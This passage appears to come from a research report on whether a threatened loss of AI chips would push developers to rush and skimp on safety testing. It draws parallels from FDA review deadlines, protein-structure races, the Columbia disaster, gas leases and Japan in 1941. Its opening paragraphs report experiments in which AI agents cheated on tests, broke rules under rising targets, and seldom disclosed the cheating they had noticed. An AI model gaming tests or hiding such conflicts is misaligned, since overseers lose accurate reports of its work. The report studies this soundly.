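Other tests also give mixed results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that stressful prompts, including warnings that a model would be replaced if it lost, changed cheating in puzzle games less than expected. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports that, as their performance targets rose, some agents in simulated businesses started to break rules they had previously kept, while others continued to comply. Rising targets resemble a manager's demand for more output, which can occur with or without a supply threat.

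When a developer is in a hurry, its choice of model and the clarity of its instructions may therefore matter more than any deadline it mentions to the model. The greater danger may be that a rushed manager writes vague instructions, or accepts an agent's report that all the tests passed without checking how they passed. Three models cheated in Ozer and Nti's registered experiment. In the cases where they cheated, their reasoning identified the conflict between the tests and the instructions 95 percent of the time, but they clearly disclosed it only 27 percent of the time.

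## What records show about organisations working to deadlines

Regulators, scientists and engineers who work to deadlines leave records that others can check years later. They also have more at stake than participants in an experiment, risking careers, budgets and sometimes lives rather than a few pounds and perhaps an hour of their time. But nobody assigned their deadlines at random, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell what effect the deadlines had. The most detailed evidence comes from the approval of new drugs.

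### A regulator that could lose its funding

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell. Critics complained for years that it took too long, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more staff. In return, by 1997 the FDA was supposed to review 90 percent of standard drugs within 12 months, and 90 percent of priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, within six. Congress later shortened the standard limit to ten months.

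Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, explain why the FDA had a strong incentive to meet these limits. The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the understanding was that Congress would not renew it if the FDA missed its goals. The FDA would then have lost tens of millions of dollars for staff.

The FDA therefore faced a threat to its supply of money and people. But it could keep that supply by meeting its deadlines, whereas a developer whose government plans to stop chip deliveries can't usually prevent this by releasing a model sooner. The FDA's position was closer to that of a start-up whose investors will pay for more computing only if it launches on time. Its experience is mostly relevant to the safety link, because it shows what happened to the quality of decisions once the schedule had tightened.

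*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. After a law set a six-month deadline for reviewing priority drugs, the estimate for those drugs peaked in month six, at about eight times the figure for month four. It was also high in month seven, so the FDA did not stop prioritising a drug as soon as its review was late.

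Standard drugs give clearer evidence that the deadline mattered. Approvals bunched in month 12 under the 12-month limit, then in month ten when the limit changed to ten months. It is hard to think of anything else that would have moved the peak.

The researchers then looked at 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before it with drugs approved at any other time. The odds that the FDA later added a boxed warning, its most prominent safety warning, were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs. If 4 percent of the other drugs got such a warning, for example, about 12 percent of the near-deadline drugs would. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but this figure is very imprecise because safety withdrawals are rare. The standard errors imply plausible ranges of roughly 1.2 to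 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

### What a late review leaves out

Companies finish their clinical trials before they apply for approval, so a review deadline cannot shorten the trials. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA may consult outside experts and settles the wording of the drug's label. The label tells doctors who should take the drug, at what dose and with what precautions. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they worried that they had too little time to debate applications and rushed to finish labels.

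In line with this explanation, drugs that faced a deadline were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Drugs approved close to the deadline also seemed less likely to get a committee review than those approved at other times, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether the missing consultations caused the later safety problems.

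An AI developer makes comparable decisions shortly before a launch, when it interprets test results and chooses safeguards and limits on use. It could run every planned test and still leave itself too little time to act on the results.

### Were the late drugs simply harder to judge?

A difficult drug may take up all the time allowed and turn out to be more dangerous, whether or not anyone rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it, priority status, the company's experience and the year, and repeated the analysis on drugs matched for similar characteristics. But these adjustments cannot fully account for how worried the reviewers were.

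The 2007 paper by Carpenter and colleagues offers a better test. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved just after the deadline should have done at least as badly as those approved just before it, since they took even longer to approve. But the two groups' later records differed substantially. The comparison isn't decisive, because the FDA may have let a deadline pass when it wanted a company to fix a problem first. The extra time would then have made those drugs safer, which is roughly what critics of the deadlines believe.

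FDA officials have disputed the finding since Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first published it in 2008, when Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple questioned its robustness. The 2012 paper covers a longer period, so its estimates are a better guide than the original ones. It also reports several analyses of the data. Their results varied somewhat, but none showed significantly fewer safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline.

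Nardinelli and Lanthier later worked with Schick, Miller and colleagues on a broader study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017). They found that priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were more likely to get a new boxed warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons. Most other easily measured information from a review did not predict these problems, and they concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid them with the data they have. If so, a few more weeks of review would achieve little. However, expert discussions about how to word a warning are hard to measure, so the study may have missed their effect.

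*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is good evidence against the idea that the law made new drugs much more dangerous overall, but it does not contradict the finding about drugs approved near the deadline. Suppose that 8 percent of drugs needed a new boxed warning before the law. After it, a third of approvals come near the deadline, and 14 percent of those drugs need a warning, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The overall rate is still 8 percent, although the odds of a warning are about three times as high for drugs approved near the deadline as for other drugs.

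Something like this may well have happened, because the law also paid for more reviewers. Employment at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadline harmed a minority.

### Rushing before the holidays

Reviewers also hurry when no funding depends on it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 percent of approvals, more than twice the average for other months, and approvals also surged at the end of each month. As far as the researchers know, none of these countries formally judges its drug regulator by how many drugs it approves in a calendar year. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so a rush to improve those figures would have come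 in September.

Holidays provide a check on this result. Drug approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the US but not elsewhere, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the US or Europe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a break. Regulators also approve especially many drugs in December when they have approved few earlier in the year.

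Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious harm, including hospital admissions and deaths, and drugs approved in especially busy Decembers had even more. These drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review, so regulators do not appear to have been saving their hardest cases for December. Companies also did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision.

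Reports of harm are an imperfect measure of safety, because doctors and patients don't report everything and popular drugs generate more reports. Cohen and colleagues use these reports to estimate roughly that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not observe the benefits of earlier treatment, so they do not say whether the rush did more harm than good.

The holiday results complicate the comparison between the FDA's deadlines and a threatened cutoff. If reviewers rush before Thanksgiving, when they have little to lose by waiting, then some of the bunching at formal deadlines may also come from simply wanting to finish. AI companies have holidays and quarterly targets too. If a company cut its tests in the December before a chip ban, we would need to know what it did in other Decembers before attributing the cuts to the ban.

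Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies in a summary published by the Cato Institute. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly, or put some of the drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before giving final permission. An AI developer could adopt the second idea by having another team re-examine any model it had approved in a hurry, although this would use up some of the time it had hoped to save.

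### Scientists who fear being scooped

Biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, partly to help others design drugs. They deposit the results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures to test whether competition makes scientists less careful. Their sample of 20,434 structures included only the first one solved for each protein, because scientists who solve it later are no longer competing to be first.

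Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts available before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams. Projects typically took 1.8 years, and scientists finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner, but the results scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. A drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

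Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the gap in quality between important proteins and others. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. The gap also doesn't seem to arise because careless scientists choose the most important projects. Among structures from the same senior scientist, the high-potential ones still scored about 0.5 standard deviations lower than the others.

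For a stronger test, Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These groups receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they lose much less than a university laboratory if another team finishes first. If important proteins are harder in some unmeasured way, both kinds of team should struggle with them. The quality of the structural genomics groups' work fell as potential rose, but less steeply than other scientists' did. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made other scientists finish high-potential structures over four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may feel some competition too.

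They also ran a survey experiment that asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. It told some of them that a rival team was probably working on the same thing, and the others that they almost certainly had no rival. Among the 309 people who replied, those with a rival expected to need 11 months, while those without one expected to need 17. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code, and their average score on a list of six checks was 3.4 percent lower.

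The scientists expected to save about a third of their time while skipping very few checks. They may have been embarrassed to admit they would skip more, and the survey did not measure how thoroughly they would do each one. Still, the result suggests that a project that finishes six months early has not necessarily lost six months of safety work. The larger fall in quality among real structures suggests that much of the damage may not show up in a list of completed checks.

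Hill and Stein repeated the survey in other sciences, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 complete replies. Competition made scientists in every field expect to finish sooner, and those in nearly every field planned fewer checks. But fewer than a tenth of the scientists responded, and people who worry about rushed science may have been more likely to reply.

All of this evidence concerns fear of a rival rather than the threat of a supply cutoff. Hill and Stein note that scientists have no reason to rush if they lose nothing by finishing second.

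Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI developer can likewise repair a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

### The space shuttle Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines both the physical cause and the decisions that led NASA to overlook the damage.

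Like the FDA, NASA had to meet deadlines to keep its support. It was working towards a launch on 19 February 2004 carrying Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the US part of the International Space Station. According to a passage of the report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA "on probation". NASA had to show it could keep to its schedule and budget, or construction might stop at a much smaller station than it wanted.

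The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed "intense schedule pressure" at NASA to a launch date that it called an artificial requirement. As earlier flights slipped, the remaining work had to fit into less time. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters gave staff a screen saver that counted down to the launch. At a press conference reported by SpaceRef, board member Steven Wallace said there was a line between building morale and adding "another subtle form of pressure".

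After Columbia's launch, engineers who had seen film of the foam strike tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but failed each time. Senior managers did not believe foam could endanger the flight, and they discussed the damage mainly as a repair that might delay later launches. The engineers found that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, instead of proving it was safe as they were used to doing, and they had little hope of doing so without photographs.

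NASA's managers refused an extra inspection that the circumstances called for, but they had not cancelled a planned one to save time. A company facing a deadline may be most likely to cut corners in the same way, because everyone can see when it drops a scheduled test, while few outsiders will learn that it refused a request for a follow-up.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". It blamed the deadline only in part. Shuttles had been losing foam for two decades, and the Board wrote that NASA had grown used to this "without sufficient engineering justification". Safety staff who should have objected stayed silent. The deadline probably made managers less willing to stop and reconsider, but they had learned to ignore foam loss long before the deadline existed.

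*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the accident board's chairman, as saying that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. An investigator who interviewed only an AI company's executives could easily miss such pressure.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and that this pressure led it to cut costs and protect the schedule. Although Boeing feared losing customers and NASA feared losing political support, employees at both had trouble getting their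 concerns to anyone who would act on them.

### Why accidents cannot give a rate

Accident investigations alone cannot show whether schedule pressure raises risk, because governments do not usually investigate projects that ended well. Suppose investigators find schedule pressure in eight out of ten accidents. If eight out of ten successful projects were also under pressure, then pressure made no difference to the risk. Checking this requires knowing how many projects ended well with schedule pressure and how many did without it.

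NASA was already working towards the Node 2 date when it flew shuttles in October and November 2002. Foam broke off during the October launch, as it later did during Columbia's, but both crews came home safely. If Columbia's wing had survived, the refusal to take photographs would probably have remained a minor internal disagreement.

Investigators also start out knowing which warning turned out to be right. Engineers on a complex project raise many concerns, most of which come to nothing, and a manager has to decide at the time which ones justify a delay. The emails and meeting notes in an accident report can show how a particular warning got lost, but not how often deadlines have this effect. The drug and protein studies are more useful for that because their samples include drugs that caused no trouble and protein structures that were sound.

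### Deadlines and speed that did little harm

The structural genomics groups finished more than a year sooner than other scientists on average, and the quality of their structures was as good or better. They chose somewhat simpler proteins, which partly explains the difference. They also seldom wrote a paper before depositing their results, whereas university scientists usually waited until they had a draft ready. This saved time on writing and left it for the structure itself. They spent slightly longer on the most important proteins than on others.

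Drug companies can also save time before the FDA's final review begins, without shortening the review itself. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) discusses research on the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme, which gives companies closer advice from officials during testing of a promising drug. A company that learns early what evidence the FDA will want is less likely to run the wrong trial and have to start again.

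Extra resources also seem to matter. The FDA received money for more reviewers along with its deadlines, and the overall rate of boxed warnings did not change significantly. NASA's deadline followed years of budget cuts. The two organisations differed in many other ways, so this comparison can only suggest that a deadline does more harm where people are already stretched.

In laboratory experiments, too, people who played alone against a fixed time limit were more careful than those who faced a rival. A time limit may do little harm if people can save time on unimportant work and no rival will get the result first.

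A developer that expects to lose its chips will usually be short of resources, so its position is more like NASA's than the FDA's. It may still be able to finish sooner and keep its tests by postponing something unimportant, such as a product feature or a technical report, much as the structural genomics groups gave up their papers. This is easier a year before the cutoff than in the last few weeks, when testing may be the only work left to shorten.

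## What happened when others expected to lose a supply or a right

NASA and the FDA could keep their funding by meeting their deadlines. But oil companies, forest owners and governments have sometimes expected to lose something they could not easily replace, as an AI developer might lose its chips. Their behaviour is good evidence on whether people who expect a loss make shorter-term plans and act sooner. It is weaker evidence on whether they cut safety work, because few of them had anything comparable to cut.

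### Gas leases that expire unless someone drills

In the US, a company that wants to drill for gas usually leases the right from the owner of the minerals. The lease sets a date by which the company must drill a producing well or lose its rights. One well keeps the lease for as long as the gas flows, and the company can then add more wells whenever it likes. Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, studied 1,226 blocks of land in Louisiana's Haynesville Shale, most of them about a square mile. About 92 percent of the leases there set a three-year deadline.

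Companies left much of the drilling until just before the leases ran out. *Supplement to “Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development”* (2024) compares the number of wells started each quarter with a smooth trend. In the last quarter before a block's first lease expired, companies started roughly three times as many wells as the trend predicts, or about 61 extra. They started about 13 extra in the quarter before that, and no clear excess after the lease expired. Adjusting for the calendar date did not remove the surge, so high gas prices in particular months do not explain it.

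Some leases let the company pay to extend them by two years. When the first lease to expire had this option, the surge before the original date was smaller, and a larger surge came just before the extended date. The extra time seems to have delayed part of the rush rather than preventing it.

Of the 712 blocks where companies drilled, 74 percent had only one well. This suggests that many companies were drilling to keep the land for later, and Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that companies could expect to lose money on some of the last-minute wells. A company can still come out ahead by spending $10 million on a well that returns $9 million if doing so preserves its right to drill other wells worth $3 million. Companies drilled no Haynesville wells on the other 514 blocks, and presumably let most of those leases expire.

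The hurried wells were not obviously worse. They were complete and productive, and their output, cost and water use were not remarkably low. Water use matters because crews pump water underground to crack the rock, and a company that uses less saves money but gets less gas. These measures don't cover spills or injuries to workers, however, so they cannot rule out shortcuts on safety.

One likely reason the wells held up is that a company usually had only to start drilling by the deadline, since it could keep its lease while it was actively drilling. A ban on chip use that exempted training runs already under way would create a similar incentive. Developers might hurry to start a run, perhaps with poor preparation, and then test the model at their usual pace. They would not have that option if a cutoff stopped every machine on the same day.

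The rush also did some good. Landowners typically took a quarter of the revenue, while the company paid all the costs. If a well costs $10 million and brings in $12 million, drilling it creates value, but the company receives only $9 million and prefers to wait for a better price. The deadline discourages this delay, and Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that it recovers 7.3 percent of the value lost to a 25 percent royalty. Some of the time a threatened AI developer saves might likewise come from cutting delays that benefited no one.

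### Cutting trees before a woodpecker arrives

Some landowners know they might lose a right but, unlike leaseholders, don't know when. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the American South, nests in old pines. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose trees house a colony may not damage its habitat, which could mean giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000. The owner can legally cut the trees before the birds arrive.

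Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners in North Carolina did so, using 1,199 forest plots surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990. The birds can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home, so Lueck and Michael used the number of colonies within that distance to measure the threat. For a stand of 50-year-old trees, the estimated chance of logging between the surveys was 44.1 percent with no colonies nearby and 50.9 percent with 171.

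Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly earlier. The average would be the same if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70 and the others changed nothing. They describe one landowner, Ben Cone, who went from cutting at 80 years to cutting at 40. The average response of AI companies to a threat could likewise come from a few companies changing their plans drastically while most carry on as before.

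The statistical evidence is fairly thin, because the effect was barely significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles and not significant for colonies within five. But Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more inclined to log and tended to clear-cut, removing all the trees at once. This changed how they logged as well as when, so it is the closest parallel in these forests to cutting corners.

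Logging early cost the owners little, because someone who grows southern pine only for timber would cut it at 30 to 35 years anyway. Most of the harm fell on the woodpeckers and on people who value old forest. An AI developer that skips safety work similarly passes part of the risk to others. Yet most owners do not seem to have logged early, even though it was a cheap and legal way to escape the threat.

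A firmer threat seems to have produced a much bigger response. In early 1999, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. According to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite, landowners then developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year. They knew the rules were coming and could dig a ditch quickly, whereas forest owners didn't know whether the bird would ever come.

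Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence that the early logging continued in the 1990s. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that halved the area an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 it began to promise owners who looked after their existing birds that it would not restrict them further. The timing suggests that owners rushed less to log because they had less to lose, though other conditions may have changed as well. Lueck and Michael also found that rules to protect the northern spotted owl reduced logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest. The managers of a public forest do not own the timber, so they had less reason to log before the rules took effect.

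### Insecure ownership and expected regulation

Fear of losing ownership affects the use of forests and oil fields differently. In theory, an owner who fears losing a resource can use it up faster but may also stop investing in new equipment. Bohn and Deacon tested this by comparing countries. They estimated how the type of government and the level of political violence affected investment across each economy, then used the results to build an index of how secure ownership was. They compared this index with each country's use of its forests and petroleum.

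Across 62 developing countries, forests shrank faster where ownership was less secure, according to *Be careful what you wish for*, a commentary from Duke University. Oil extraction, by contrast, was slower. According to *Tenure security private time preference and use of natural resources* (Godoy et al., 2001), political uncertainty slowed the extraction of oil, gas and hard minerals because companies must spend heavily on exploration and development before they can produce anything. A farmer with simple tools can clear a forest without such an outlay.

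A comparison of countries cannot isolate the effect of fearing a loss. A government that cannot guarantee ownership may also be unable to stop illegal logging, and violence can drive oil workers away whatever their employer expects. But these problems alone would not explain why the split depends on the cost of getting started, so the result supports the prediction that a threatened developer would invest less if most of its spending were still ahead.

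Expected regulation does not always cause a rush either. The green paradox predicts that fuel owners will sell more before a strict policy takes effect. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested this prediction in the American coal market. In 1990 Congress passed limits on power plants' sulphur emissions that would start in 1995, which gave the owners of high-sulphur coal several years to sell more. Coal prices did fall, as the theory predicts, and plants may have burned somewhat more coal overall, but there was no evidence that they burned more high-sulphur coal. The researchers attribute this to market conditions and other regulations.

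The mine owners may therefore have wanted to hurry but found too few buyers who could use the extra coal. Similarly, an AI developer that fears a cutoff cannot train its next model sooner if it needs a new data centre and the builders cannot finish it any faster.

### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States, Britain and the Netherlands is the best-documented case of a government planning how to respond to a lost supply. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the US. The freeze left Japan without the dollars to buy American oil, and the British and Dutch supported it. In *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, Morton calls the result an economic blockade.

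Japan had prepared for trouble by buying 660 million yen worth of critical materials since late 1940, according to Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the Planning Board that coordinated the war economy. It is less clear whether its leaders expected a complete break. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar account by former Japanese officers, reports that they thought the chance was at most even. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, from the same series, calls the embargo a complete surprise. Leaders who thought a break about as likely as not should not have been completely surprised by the embargo, so at least one of these accounts is probably exaggerated.

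Officials then estimated how long the remaining oil would last. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. At a conference in early September, Planning Board President Suzuki predicted that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). The two estimates may have covered different stocks, but by either one Japan had at least nine months of fuel left.

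Its leaders gave themselves much less time than that. On 6 September they agreed to commit to war if talks with the US showed no promise by early October. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* explains that the armed forces wanted a fixed date partly so that they could start fighting while they still had enough fuel to carry out their plans. Even if the attack to seize new oil fields succeeded, Suzuki expected that it would take about six months to get any supplies from the captured territory and two years to make full use of them.

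A developer might face a similar calculation. If its chips will stop working in twelve months and training takes four, it has to start training within eight months. Managers may feel the pressure long before the cutoff, although starting training does not itself require them to drop any tests.

Japan had reasons to act early besides its shrinking oil supply. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) warned that Japan would find it difficult to oppose American forces by the second half of 1942. The best season for military operations was also approaching.

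In late October, Japan's government and military studied the effects of waiting until March 1942 to attack. According to *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), a delay looked better for foreign relations, but the high command considered it disastrous. It pointed out that Allied air strength in the region had grown by a little over 10 percent in two months, that about 4,000 more soldiers were reaching the Philippines and Malaya each month, and that by spring Japan might also have to fight the Soviet Union. Oil does not appear in this explanation, but officials studied supplies separately and no detailed record of that study survives, so oil may still have mattered. Even with plenty of oil, though, the high command would have had reasons to attack before March.

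The deadline for a decision moved several times. The military chiefs asked for an answer by 15 October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye wanted to keep negotiating and resigned when the war minister, Hideki Tojo, would not agree. Tojo's new government set a deadline of 25 November, then extended it to the 29th, and Japan attacked in early December. The deadlines were therefore partly political, and officials could postpone them.

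Preparing to act by a set date also made it harder not to act. According to JACAR, a Japanese archive of official records, Tojo argued on 12 October that army preparations were already under way and that the government needed a reliable basis for stopping them. Morton notes that Tojo read the September agreement as a decision for war, while Konoye apparently did not.

### How much did the embargo matter?

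Historians disagree about whether the embargo caused the war or only hastened it. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* takes the first view, claiming that the loss of oil "virtually forced" Japan to study plans for war against all three powers. Its timeline lends this some support. Until the summer of 1941, Japan had no unified plan for fighting them all at once, and the army and navy agreed on one within about three weeks of the freeze. But former officers wrote the study, and they had an obvious interest in presenting the war as forced on them.

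Japan had also been moving towards war for years. It had adopted a programme of expansion in 1936 and had been fighting in China since 1937. Admiral Yamamoto began planning the attack on Pearl Harbor in January 1941. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, the government decided to advance south even if this risked war with Britain and the US. Japan could probably have recovered its oil by withdrawing from China. Konoye was prepared to do this, at least for a time, but Tojo refused.

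The embargo therefore explains the timing of the attack better than its aims. It also made waiting look worse. Suzuki thought Japan would collapse within two years if the blockade continued. Officials considered producing more synthetic oil, but Japan never had enough. By the same arithmetic as in the invented developer's case, leaders who thought the alternative was worth only a fifth as much as victory would fight for any chance of winning above one in five. Nagano doubted the navy could win a sweeping victory before its oil ran out, and according to *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, the navy minister liked Japan's chances in the early stages but had doubts about a third year.

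Japan's case is good evidence for the horizon link and the schedule link. Its government had hoped to expand gradually, but it began to plan in weeks once its oil was running out. But Japan could have kept the peace by giving up its conquests, and an AI developer may be able to give up less to satisfy a government that threatens its chip supply. Japan was also deciding whether to fight at all, so its choice does not show whether people under this kind of pressure skip routine checks.

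### Russian airlines after the parts stopped

Russian airlines had almost no time to rush before they lost their supply of foreign aircraft and parts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the sale of both to Russia, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supporting their planes there within days. The airlines kept hundreds of leased foreign jets but could no longer maintain them in the usual way.

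In August 2022, Reuters reported that airlines including Aeroflot had started stripping some jets for parts. The Russian government had advised this so that the remaining foreign planes could keep flying until at least 2025. Journalists counted more technical failures in 2023 than in the year before. Such counts depend on which failures become public, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much more dangerous flying became.

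If maintenance did get worse, it was because the airlines lacked parts and technical support, not because they were rushing to finish something before a cutoff. Damage from such a shortage begins after the supply ends and grows as stocks run down. Similarly, if an AI developer tested its models less in the year after losing its chip supply, that would not show that the threat had made it hurry.

### What separated the rushes from the other responses

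| Who faced the loss | Warning | Substitutes or ways out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana gas companies | Exact date, usually three years ahead | Drill one well, or sometimes pay for two more years | Many rushed to start a well; others let the lease go |
| North Carolina forest owners | No date | Cut the trees before birds arrived | A modest increase in early logging |
| North Carolina wetland owners | New rules proposed | Drain the land first | A large rush within months |
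| Owners of high-sulphur coal | A little over four years | Sell more coal, if plants would take it | Lower prices but no clear rush |
| Oil companies in unstable countries | Continuing risk, no date | Invest elsewhere | Less investment and slower extraction |
| Japan's government | Months of tension, then a sudden embargo | Too little synthetic oil; refused to leave China | Hoarded materials, then went to war |
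| Russian airlines | Almost none | Take parts from other planes | Ran down the fleet they had |

Gas companies rushed despite a long warning. They usually had three years but still did much of their drilling in the last few months. Wetland owners hurried as soon as they heard about the new rules. Both groups could secure what they were about to lose with one quick step. The coal owners also had years of warning, but they could not make power plants buy more high-sulphur coal. Releasing a model early would not usually save a developer's chip supply, so the developer has less reason to rush than a gas company whose lease is about to expire.

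The effects of substitutes varied more. An oil company that could move its money to a safer country did so, and extraction slowed. Japan had too little synthetic oil to make waiting attractive. Russian airlines kept planes flying with parts from dismantled ones, but each plane they dismantled shrank their fleet.

Hoarding depends on whether the supply can be stored. Japan could store materials while other countries were still selling them, and it began to do so months before the embargo. Russia's airlines had no comparable period to stockpile parts when Russia invaded Ukraine. A developer that expects a ban on chip sales is in a better position than either, because it can buy chips before the ban and, unlike oil, chips can be used repeatedly.

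## What AI developers did when their supply was threatened

Since 2019, Chinese technology companies have repeatedly had to decide whether to buy chips before the US blocked the sales. They have faced the threat of a cutoff for longer than any other AI developers, so they are the closest real case. Journalists have reported a good deal about what these companies bought and where they trained their models. It is harder to find out how thoroughly they tested the models, because most of the evidence is what they chose to publish.

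### How much warning the rules gave

In May 2019 the US put Huawei, which makes phones, network equipment and chips, on its Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Huawei could still have its own chip designs made in Taiwan. A year later the US blocked this too, but gave factories 120 days to finish chips already in production. In 2022 it introduced controls on Nvidia's AI chips.

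| Announced | What the US restricted | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Chips made for Huawei with US technology | 120 days |
| August to October 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips for China | Almost none |
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rules | 30 days on paper, six in practice |
| January 2025 | AI chips for most of the world | 120 days, but never enforced |
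| April 2025 | The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China | None |
| November 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Three days for new chips, 90 more for existing services |

The rules did not always take effect on their official dates. Six days after announcing the 2023 rule, the US told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would drop the worldwide licence requirements announced that January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, formally withdraws those requirements.

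Relaxations of US chip export controls were no easier to predict than new restrictions. The US allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, a few months after stopping them, and later let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, subject to what Chatham House describes as a 25 percent tariff. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China after $2.4 billion in sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

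A Chinese developer could therefore expect controls to tighten over the years, but could not safely plan around a particular date. Its situation was closer to facing a cutoff that might come at any time than a known deadline it could beat only by hurrying, so it was probably under less pressure to rush.

The November 2026 rule closed a gap that *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) had described ten days earlier. Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could rent them from data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) puts this at about 750 H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s.

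According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, the company trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips and used about 2.79 million chip-hours, which works out at 57 days. On 750 chips of the same speed, the training would have taken about 155 days. A developer that had to stay below the threshold could still train a model of that size, but it would finish more than three months later.

### Buying ahead

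Huawei began stockpiling soon after it landed on the Entity List. Its inventories reached about 167 billion yuan at the end of 2019, up 73 percent in a year. Guo Ping, then its rotating chairman, said in September 2020 that the last chips had reached its warehouses mid-month, as the 120-day period ended.

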